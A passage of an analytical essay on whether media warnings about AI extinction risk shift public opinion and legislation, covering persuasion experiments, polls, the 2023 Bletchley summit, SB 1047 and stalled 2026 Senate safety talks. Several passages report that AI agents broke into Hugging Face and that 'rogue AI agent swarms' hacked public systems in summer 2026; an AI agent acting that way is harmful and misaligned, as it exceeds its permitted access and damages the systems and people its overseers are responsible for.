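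The experiments have other limits. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times, which kept the writing consistent but removed differences in tone, such as those between a tabloid and a financial newspaper. People answered immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day. The control group had also lived through a year of extinction headlines, so the experiments measured the effect of reading five more headlines. The experiments also took place two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

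Ratings also cannot show whether extinction stories take space from other stories or divert money from a regulator's other work. To test the effect of printing one story instead of another, researchers would have to compare people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms, rather than with people who read nothing.

### How far one op-ed can move its readers

A headline takes a few seconds to read, while an op-ed has room for an argument. The best evidence on op-eds comes from an experiment that had nothing to do with AI. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, recruited 3,571 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They also recruited 2,181 members of what they called the elite, including journalists, congressional staff, law professors and bankers. Some participants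 read one of five published op-eds, laid out as in the original newspaper or magazine, and the rest read nothing. All five argued for libertarian positions. (Ekins and Kirby worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which paid the participants and let the researchers publish whatever they found.)

The table shows how far each op-ed moved its readers toward the author's view, on a seven-point scale.

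| Subject of the op-ed | Public | Elite |
|---|---|---|
| Funding for Amtrak, the passenger railroad | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Climate change | 0.43 | Not tested |
| A flat income tax | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Health care for veterans | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| The benefits of Wall Street | 0.92 | 0.79 |

All of these effects are statistically significant except the one for veterans' health care among the elite. When Coppock and colleagues combined several questions on each subject, the op-eds had about half as much effect on the elite as on the public. *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* gives the corrected averages as 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary) for the elite and 0.52 for the public. In the public sample, an op-ed raised agreement with its author by about 20 percentage points, which would be the difference between 50 percent of the control group agreeing and 70 percent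 of readers. Democrats moved in the same direction as Republicans, but less on average.

Ten days later, about half of the effect remained in both groups. After 30 days, it had hardly declined any further among the public. (The researchers did not contact the elite a third time.) They suggest that an op-ed works partly by bringing certain considerations to mind, which wears off, and partly by giving readers information, which they keep. If that is right, the effect of a headline should wear off faster than that of an op-ed, because a headline contains less information.

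The climate op-ed is the closest of the five to the dispute about AI. The atmospheric scientist Richard Lindzen wrote it to defend researchers who challenge what he called alarmist claims, and it moved readers toward seeing climate change as less of a problem. Most climate scientists disagree with Lindzen, so a scientist's op-ed can persuade people of a minority view. A skeptic writing about AI could presumably persuade them as easily as Hinton could. Newspaper readers may see both a warning and a rebuttal, which might leave them about where they started, but nobody in the experiment read a rebuttal.

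Even a persuasive op-ed has little effect on national opinion, because few people read it. Coppock and colleagues estimated that the most successful op-eds reach about 0.2 percent of American adults. If a tenth of those readers change their minds, national opinion moves by 0.02 percentage points. At that rate, moving opinion by one percentage point would take 50 op-eds, each with different readers, or about 100 if half the effect fades. The researchers warn that the effects they measured may be an upper limit, since newspaper readers can skip an article whose headline annoys them.

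The smaller effect on the elite may matter more to someone who wants to change a law, because a congressional aide who changes their mind can help write a bill, while most readers can only vote or complain.

### The message that came last

Campaigners usually want people to act, but a text may change readers' ratings without getting them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which warnings about AI would make Americans most likely to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They work for organizations that want stronger AI policy or help others campaign: the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank.

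The study tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people on October 20 and 21, 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Each message was shown about 3,500 times in all. A theme scored well if people picked its messages as the most compelling more often than as the least.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk were more likely to be judged least compelling than most compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. The average for mental health was lowered by one message written as a very short story, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, mental health messages would have been judged most compelling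 about as often as least compelling.

*From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations' website summary of the paper, describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", and so does the paper's abstract. But the results section reports that existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. That exception matters to campaigners because people of that age are an obvious audience for a long-term warning.

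Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why warnings of extinction might be a poor way to get people's attention. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves itself faster and faster seems unreal to them. And they respond best to things they can connect with their own lives, which is easier with a lost job than with an AI takeover that has never happened. All three reasons are plausible, but they come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that any of them applies to AI.

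They also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout the publicity for the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. Search figures fluctuate with the news, as they acknowledge, but here those fluctuations are the relevant evidence. Reports about one teenager seem to have raised interest in regulation more than the warning about human extinction did.

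### Talking about jobs to prevent extinction

The paper recommends that people who fear a catastrophe campaign on harms the public already cares about. This is a strange reversal of the distraction hypothesis, because some of the people whom critics accuse of talking too much about extinction are proposing to talk about it less.

The plan depends on laws that would help with both kinds of danger. After a chatbot contributes to a suicide, a legislature might require companies to test models before release, pay for independent audits, accept liability for damage and protect whistleblowers. A government with inspectors and audit rules would be better prepared for a more dangerous system. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that the campaign might instead stop at "shallow interventions", such as age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without addressing the larger problem.

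That risk seems greatest for job loss, the theme that scored highest. Safety tests can catch a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but they won't protect a truck driver's job, because an AI system that drives safely is a better replacement for the driver. Voters worried about work are more likely to want retraining or a tax on automation, neither of which makes an AI system easier to control. Another problem is that people in the paper's focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but seldom saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

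Another objection is that choosing a topic because it tests well can be dishonest. Suppose a scientist expects AI to escape control within ten years but writes an op-ed about unemployment because that topic tested better. Even if every sentence is true, readers will reasonably assume that unemployment is what worries the scientist, and they will judge the proposed law as a solution to unemployment. The scientist is hiding one danger behind another, much as Pielke's stealth issue advocate hides a policy behind the science. The method could also backfire. David Sacks already blames the alarm about AI on a well-funded campaign, and he could cite a published plan to raise one fear in order to address another as evidence.

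The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* takes a more honest approach, recommending only that writers bring up extinction later. It insists that an audience's preference for hearing about data centers does not make the risk any smaller. A writer who does care about jobs, says so, and then explains a greater worry has not misled anybody, though some readers will stop before they reach that worry.

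The essay and the paper give conflicting accounts of how public concern about losing control of AI has changed. According to the essay, the Seismic Foundation found that it fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. The paper cites the same foundation and a British government survey to claim that it has held steady at around 60 percent. The figures probably come from different survey questions. Until someone explains the discrepancy, neither figure is good evidence that extinction warnings have failed.

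### An incident persuades people whom executives do not

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that political consultants held in July and August 2026, with separate groups for conservatives and liberals, and for men and women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to a script, to show how they felt about each sentence. The script combined several messages, beginning with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then turning to catastrophe and ending with regulation.

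In July, Engagious used a script that gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The full story of the break-in at Hugging Face had come out by August, so Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer seemed like fearmongering to them.

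This is useful evidence about what to try, but it is weaker than an experiment because Engagious changed several things at once. In the August script, it also acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had been poorly received, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. No comparison group heard the old script in August, and focus groups are small. Still, the finding that at least some listeners want evidence fits Ball's and Bode's complaint that interviewers accepted frightening claims without asking for any.

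The participants backed six specific measures, including incident reports and an emergency off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but grudgingly accepted particular rules. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if America did, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants did not believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy. Engagious's clients might have written a better script if they had wanted it to win, so the result is weak evidence of how Andreessen's argument would do in his own words.

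Describing a real incident can make a risk easier to imagine. The blog post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* recommends stories with a human face, but warns that they can go too far, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have done for nuclear power. Vividness alone may not be enough. The vivid story about the AI therapist did badly in the message test, while the Hugging Face story had the advantage of being true.

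People who come to hear an expert can change their minds a lot in one evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent after the Harvard event, a talk followed by a two-sided conversation. Those who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their views the most. There was no control group, though little else is likely to have changed their minds during the talk. However, the audience had chosen to attend, which many newspaper readers would never do, and some may have wanted to please the speaker.

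People who come to see AI as riskier will not necessarily support a law to regulate it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analyzed survey answers about the European Union's rules and concluded that following news about AI mostly affects whether people know the rules exist. Support for regulation depended more on trust, on how risky people thought AI was, and on whether they thought current rules went far enough. The study did not assign participants articles to read, so it can only show correlations between their answers. But if its conclusion is right, an article about how little the law requires could win more support for regulation than another article about how dangerous AI is.

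### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Public concern was widespread by the autumn of 2026, although extinction had done badly in the message test a year earlier. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned and 35 percent who were somewhat concerned. Eighty-six percent wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

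*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll taken from September 24 to 28 by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. Sixty-four percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. The majority included 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Twenty-three percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

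Poll results depend heavily on the choices people get. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys. The Pew Research Center let people say they were equally concerned and excited about AI, and 37 percent did, while only 9 percent were more excited. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, with no middle answer, and 34 percent chose good. A company could quote Quinnipiac's 34 percent and a critic Pew's 9 percent, and the public would seem almost four times as enthusiastic in the company's version. But negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, by 52 to 9 percent at Pew and 55 to 34 percent at Quinnipiac.

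Roser left out polls of people who sign up online to take surveys, because such polls can be very inaccurate. In one, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked the same question of people recruited at random, 3 percent agreed. Hoes and Gilardi also used an online service that people sign up for, but this is a smaller problem in an experiment. If all the groups contain the same kinds of unusual people, the difference between the groups can still be informative, even though the average rating may not be.

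Press coverage may not explain these results, because concern was already growing before Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In Pew's surveys, people who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021, and by more than five to one in June 2026. Answers to one of Quinnipiac's questions also barely changed after the September alarm. In March, 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53 percent did. But this question is about daily life, so someone who became afraid of extinction that month had no reason to answer it differently.

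Averages can also hide growing differences between groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups had read about the same 22-word statement and resignations. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that in a poll taken on September 18 to 21, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. YouGov's respondents sign up online, so Roser would have excluded both polls, but the pattern matches what Engagious heard. The warnings seem to have persuaded liberals more than conservatives, perhaps because of who gave them.

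### How a common worry can be a weak message

The message test and the polls seem to contradict each other, but they measure different things, which probably explains most of the contradiction. Some people may also have changed their minds in the year between the two, when AI agents broke into several companies.

People answering a poll can say they worry about every risk, but people in the message test had to choose between messages. Suppose everyone rates four messages from 0 to 10 by how much each makes them want to act. Jobs gets a 9, children an 8, weapons a 7.5 and extinction a 7. When the four appear together, everyone picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. Extinction gets the worst possible score in the test, though nobody is indifferent to it. If every rating were five points lower, the test scores would be the same, but hardly anyone would sign a petition,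 even about jobs. A campaigner can therefore use the test to choose which message to print if there is room for only one, but not to predict whether that message will work.

Quinnipiac found the same thing within a single poll. When people rated their concern about human survival, 73 percent were concerned. When they had to say whether they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so, 52 percent chose people and 33 percent chose the agents. The AP-NORC poll had people rate the importance of protecting workers and of keeping AI under human control separately. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten called each extremely or very important, whereas jobs easily beat extinction in the message test.

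People can also worry about something without often thinking of it. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment among the problems they considered important. McCombs and Shaw asked voters a similar question in 1968. It measures agenda-setting better than asking people how concerned they are about AI, which brings the subject up. The autumn polls of 2026 mostly asked about AI directly. They show that many Americans were worried when a pollster mentioned it, but not how many would have mentioned it themselves.

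Finally, telling a pollster that one is somewhat concerned takes little effort. Someone who lies awake worrying about AI could reasonably give that answer, and so could someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent and thinks that is too high, but only the first is likely to call a senator. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to action, but their article focuses on the ratings.

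Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his first concern about AI was losing his job, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night. A man with that worry could also sincerely tell Quinnipiac that he was very concerned about human survival. But if asked which of four messages would make him write to his congressman, he would probably pick the one about the trucks.

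## Whether press attention changes law

A newspaper can influence a law without changing many readers' minds. A senator who reads that an AI researcher has resigned in alarm may call for a hearing the same day, because she expects voters to be worried or because she is worried herself. Legislators can also ignore a danger that most voters tell pollsters they fear. Two older theories of politics address when a burst of attention leads to a law.

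### Two accounts of how attention becomes policy

In the late 1970s, the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists who worked on American health and transportation policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he concluded that a major change usually needs three things at once. People in government must see some condition as a problem, specialists must have a workable proposal ready, and there must be political will, which may come from a new majority or a change in the national mood. Each of these develops mostly on its own, and the proposal often exists before the problem does. Advocates work on a favorite idea for years and then look for an event that makes it seem necessary. Kingdon called the moment when all three conditions are met a policy window, and thought most windows close quickly.

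Kingdon thought the press played a small part in changing law. The media came up as important in only about a quarter of his interviews, far less often than interest groups. He thought reporters tend to cover a story heavily for a short time and then drop it, while a bill takes months. In his view they do more to magnify something that has already begun than to start it.

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention to a problem fades. At first only experts worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is initially confident that the country can solve the problem if it tries. Later, people learn what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Some get discouraged, some get bored, and others avoid thinking about it, until a newer issue replaces it. Downs added that agencies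 and programs created during the alarm usually outlast it and continue to do some good. When he wrote, the United States already had an Environmental Protection Agency and a strong clean-air law, and both still exist.

Downs expected this cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit many other people, and are too dull to hold an audience for long. Extinction by AI fits this description awkwardly. It would hurt everyone and is not dull, but unlike job losses or higher electricity bills, it has no victims yet who could keep complaining after press coverage fades.

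The two accounts lead to different predictions about delay. If Kingdon is right, a warning that arrives when an unsympathetic party is in power may still lead to a law later, provided somebody keeps the proposal ready and the issue comes up again. If Downs is right, waiting usually weakens a law, because the public learns the cost and loses interest in the meantime.

### Britain and the European Union in 2023

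In April 2023 the Financial Times published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay by Ian Hogarth, a British investor with stakes in many AI companies, including Anthropic. Hogarth thought it would probably take a catastrophe to make governments take the danger seriously. Two months later the British government chose him to lead its taskforce on advanced AI.

| 2023 | Event | Connection to the public warnings |
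|---|---|---|
| March | Britain announces a taskforce on large AI models | None to the essay, which came later |
| April | The Financial Times publishes Hogarth's essay | |
| May 24 | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentions existential threats | The same three executives sign the extinction statement six days later |
| May 30 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement | |
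| June 7 | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety | Timing, and his remarks to reporters about the coverage |
| June 18 | The government appoints Hogarth | Timing |
| September 13 | Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, addresses the European Parliament | She quotes the extinction statement |
| November 1–2 | The summit meets at Bletchley Park | |

By that autumn, as Price noted, existential risk had been discussed in Downing Street, the White House and the European Parliament. The table shows that it reached them by different routes. Ministers had already announced the taskforce when Hogarth's essay appeared, so the essay cannot have created it. The essay may have helped him get the job, but he had also co-written a well-known annual report on AI since 2018, so officials had other reasons to know his name. A letter or an official's recollection that mentioned the essay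 would be much better evidence of its influence than the two months between its publication and his appointment.

Sunak publicly acknowledged the press coverage of the extinction statement a week before he announced the summit. But he had discussed existential threats in a meeting with three of the statement's most prominent signatories before newspapers reported it. Chief executives who can talk to a prime minister in person do not need press coverage to reach him, so the summit may owe as much to that meeting as to the coverage.

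Von der Leyen's speech has the clearest link to a warning, since she read it out, but it is the weakest evidence of an effect on law. The Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and committees of the European Parliament approved rules for the large models behind chatbots on May 11, 2023, almost three weeks before the statement. She used the quotation to argue for a new international panel of experts on AI, like the one on climate change.

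At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union signed a non-binding declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The taskforce became a permanent AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which still tests models. A government can sign such a declaration and set up such an institute without a vote in parliament. Sunak had no bill ready on advanced AI, and Kingdon would expect a sudden opportunity to be used for whatever was ready, in this case an appointment, a budget and a conference. Downs would expect the institute to survive.

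### Two American attempts that failed

The United States Senate received as much attention as Sunak did but achieved less. In May 2023, shortly before a Senate panel's hearing on AI oversight, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, was already trying to build bipartisan support for a law. He called AI "a very difficult issue" because it was so vast and changing so fast, according to Michigan Public (2023). That July he predicted a package of legislation within "months", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. His group held closed briefings that summer to make senators comfortable with the subject. Mike Rounds, a Republican in the group, wanted colleagues to understand that AI was "not a boogeyman".

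After almost a year, in May 2024, the Senate AI Working Group published a report that recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around it, according to an Associated Press story carried by DRG News (2024). The report mostly suggested topics to the Senate's committees, and the group hoped they would keep seeking outside advice. It did not lead to a comprehensive law.

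Four senators from both parties had published a framework limited to the most advanced models. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, quotes the Republican Mitt Romney on "enormous risks to national security and our humanity at large". In Kingdon's terms, the Senate had a recognized problem and at least one plan, but no majority that would vote for it.

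Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, instead blame Schumer's use of closed meetings. They run the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, and had written to him in June 2023 to object to off-the-record meetings. If they are right, the senators wasted the press attention by excluding reporters from the discussion. That is plausible, since senators can more easily accept a lobbyist's objection in private. But the open hearings that also took place did not produce a law either.

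California nearly enacted an AI safety law in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 that February to regulate models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down completely, and the state's attorney general could have sued them if a model caused a disaster they had failed to guard against. The legislature passed the bill in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, arguing that a rule based on a model's size and cost ignored whether anyone used the model for something dangerous, and could give the public a false sense of security.

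Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after national newspaper coverage and a public argument among celebrities, Nobel laureates and company executives. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns, but it leaves out the shutdown requirement. At the end of 2024, the attention to SB 1047 looked like it had failed to produce a law. By the end of 2025, it looked more like it had helped produce one slowly, though Newsom had also commissioned a report from experts between the two bills, and that may have influenced him more than the earlier headlines did.

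### From a post to a panic

Congress was moving away from regulation a year before the alarm of 2026. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, called for a "light-touch" approach in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key GOP Senator Opens AI Regulation Debate Urging a Light Touch* (2025). He wanted to let companies apply for temporary waivers from rules. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) reported that he was still interested in stopping states from regulating AI, even though the Senate had voted 99 to 1 that summer to drop such a ban.

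Coxon published his resignation on X on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he complained that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He also complained that researchers who saw the danger kept going because they feared faster rivals.

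On Wednesday, Evan Hubinger replied, "Jacob is correct here." Hubinger led Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. He gave his estimate of the risk of extinction and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could come in the next few years. The same day, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI.

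By Friday, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that most were Democrats. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill to make developers build a "kill switch" that lets a person stop an AI system. Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee, a temporary panel for a single subject.

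Senator Gallego responded to a warning about extinction by calling for a broad examination of AI. According to a press release from his office, the committee should look into national security, workers, children, privacy, civil rights, elections and AI's energy use. This is some evidence against the distraction hypothesis in Congress, though nobody has tested it there with an experiment.

Other members were unimpressed. A senior Democrat on one committee, who would not be named, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a select committee, because its members could learn about AI and "do that work for me". Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had introduced the kill-switch bill with Lieu, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudence. Bolt (2026), *The Story Behind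 the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, appeared on the conservative site Townhall under a headline saying that the story had just become "a Lot More Complicated". Republican members could therefore easily find a less heroic account of Coxon than the New York Times's.

House leaders did little. The House had four working days left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of them for a narrow bill about data centers. On September 13, he told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation". The next day, President Trump called the danger a hoax.

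### The bill that was almost ready

The Senate's Republican leaders were more active than the House's. On Thursday, two days after Coxon's post, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Senators cannot write such a bill in two days, so work on this one must have begun before Coxon resigned.

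On Saturday, *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, credited Coxon with getting Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader John Thune behind the same legislation. It also called Cruz a co-sponsor of the bill, but there was no bill to sponsor. Reuters reported on Monday that the three were still negotiating what the legislation should contain (Rozen (2026), *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*).

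Under the ideas being discussed, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. The government might also be allowed to block the release of a model it considered unsafe, though the company could challenge that decision in federal court. In return, states would lose the right to enforce some of their own AI laws. Thune told reporters that Congress could guard against the most serious threats without hurting America's position in the AI race.

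The negotiations faltered almost as soon as they drew wide attention. On September 11, a day after Semafor reported momentum, its article *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) covered disputes over how far the bill should go. On September 16, Semafor's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the election as "essentially shut." On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that their talks were at a standstill. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), adding that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

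Three weeks is fast for Downs's cycle, but the disagreement over how far to go resembles the stage at which people discover the cost of solving the problem. Downs thought the public lost interest, but here the negotiators got stuck while the public was still paying attention. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026), published by NPR in the middle of the month, reported that legislators were more willing to regulate AI but had no quick way to do it.

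### Where the proposals stood in December

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. None of the main proposals from September had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Origin | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch (Lieu and Moran) | Introduced before Coxon's post | In committee |
| Federal testing program (senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal) | Introduced in September 2025 | Not passed; the sponsors had asked for a vote on September 15 |
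| Frontier Act, a broad AI bill (representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte) | Existed before Coxon's post | Not passed |
| Testing and "duty of care" (Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune) | In negotiation before the post | No agreed text when the talks stalled on September 29 |
| Pause and ban (Sanders and Casar) | Unveiled on September 23, with a new federal agency | Not passed; Sanders was still asking colleagues for both measures |
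| Select committee (Gallego) | Proposed after the post | Other Democrats were proposing versions for the new Congress |

Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) mentions kill-switch bills among those still waiting in committee. Any bill Congress has not passed when the new members arrive in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The most ambitious proposal in the table, reported in PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), will be a little over three months old by then.

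The select committee has gained the most support. Senator Ben Ray Luján asked for one on September 29 (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). On November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper proposed one in a letter to the two Democrats competing to lead the new Senate majority. He also asked them to consider banning recursive self-improvement, so that AI systems could not advance "beyond our ability to control them" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). The next day, the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described Senate Democrats as debating how to establish guardrails quickly.

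One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, answered with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers, mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies, and liability for the risks they create (Giella (2026), *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). On December 1 Democratic senators chose Schumer instead (ABC News (2026), *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen*). Schumer, whose earlier talk of "months" led to a report in 2024, will therefore decide which AI bills reach a vote in 2027. During the September alarm he had asked for a classified briefing for all senators (*Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026)), which is unlikely to reassure Hickok and Rotenberg.

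A committee is popular partly because it regulates nobody, a chamber can create one without the president's signature, and members who disagree about extinction can all want to know more. A few House members object that it would take work away from existing committees. Downs's point about institutions applies to it, though, since a committee with its own staff would keep holding hearings after reporters had moved to another subject.

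Passing a law is harder, because most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate and Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 seats. At least four Republicans would have to join them. Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of the House and, if every senator voted, 67 votes in the Senate, including at least 11 Republicans. The election has given supporters of regulation control of the agenda, but that is only part of what Kingdon means by political will.

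Even so, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that Democrats planned to use their new majorities against the worst harms of AI. Downs would have expected the alarm to fade somewhat by then. But three months is a short test, and the autumn brought a lawsuit against the AI companies and a string of famous mathematical proofs, each of which could have renewed the alarm. It would favor Kingdon if Congress passed a testing law in 2027 after a quiet spring, while Downs would look better if the Democrats held hearings, discovered that auditors are expensive and companies object, and settled for a report.

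### What else could have moved Congress

OpenAI published its solution to the fluid flow problem on September 8, the same day as Coxon's post. A legislator who saw both stories might have believed the warning more readily because a machine had just done something that mathematicians could not. But the letters from that autumn give little evidence that the result influenced Congress. Neither Hickenlooper's letter nor the long one that campaign groups sent to the Senate's leaders on September 16 mentions it.

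The misbehavior of AI agents is a stronger rival explanation. When Hawley and Blumenthal demanded a vote on their testing program, they wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking public systems had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Van Hollen's plan also cites hacking and disruptions to computer systems. The September 16 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) cites "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents and multiple whistleblower accounts" together. Its signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies.

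The incidents had been public since late July, but Congress did not panic in August. Most people in Engagious's focus groups that month had never heard of the break-in at Hugging Face. This suggests that the incidents gave legislators a reason to speak up, and Coxon's resignation prompted them to do so. But members of Congress usually spend August at home and return after Labor Day, which fell on September 7. A legislator who had worried about rogue agents all summer might have spoken up in the second week of September even if Coxon had never resigned.

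During the election, many Democrats talked about dealing with AI if they won, and Representative Joe Morelle said Republicans "should be ashamed" of having done nothing. A candidate risks little by saying this and may win votes. Hickok and Rotenberg cite exit polls in which more than half of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their choice. That wording combines AI that might kill everyone with data centers that might raise electricity bills, so a voter worried about either could say yes. Hickenlooper's letter is written for both kinds of voter, and mentions energy costs and farmers' water before catastrophe.

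Much of the regulatory activity also began before the alarm. In June 2026 Democrats were already arguing about whether to compromise with Republicans or hold out for sweeping rules, and a leading House Democrat had undercut a bipartisan draft, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). At least four of the six proposals in the table existed in some form before September 8, so the attention can hardly have caused most of them. It may have won them more supporters or an earlier hearing, or led members who already supported them to say so on camera. New proposals did follow in October, when Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for "catastrophic" risks on the same day that a House Democrat circulated a draft to make it easier to sue AI developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp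 Down On AI Harms*). A senator on that committee would probably have written something about AI in 2026 anyway, but might not have used the word "catastrophic".

The chief executives' statements make the explanation harder still. Within a week of the post, several called for slower development, and Representative Greg Landsman argued for a law by saying that "everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated". Coxon was partly responsible for the executives' influence on Congress only if they spoke because he had embarrassed them, and they may already have planned to speak after the summer's break-ins.

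### How to tell whether coverage made the difference

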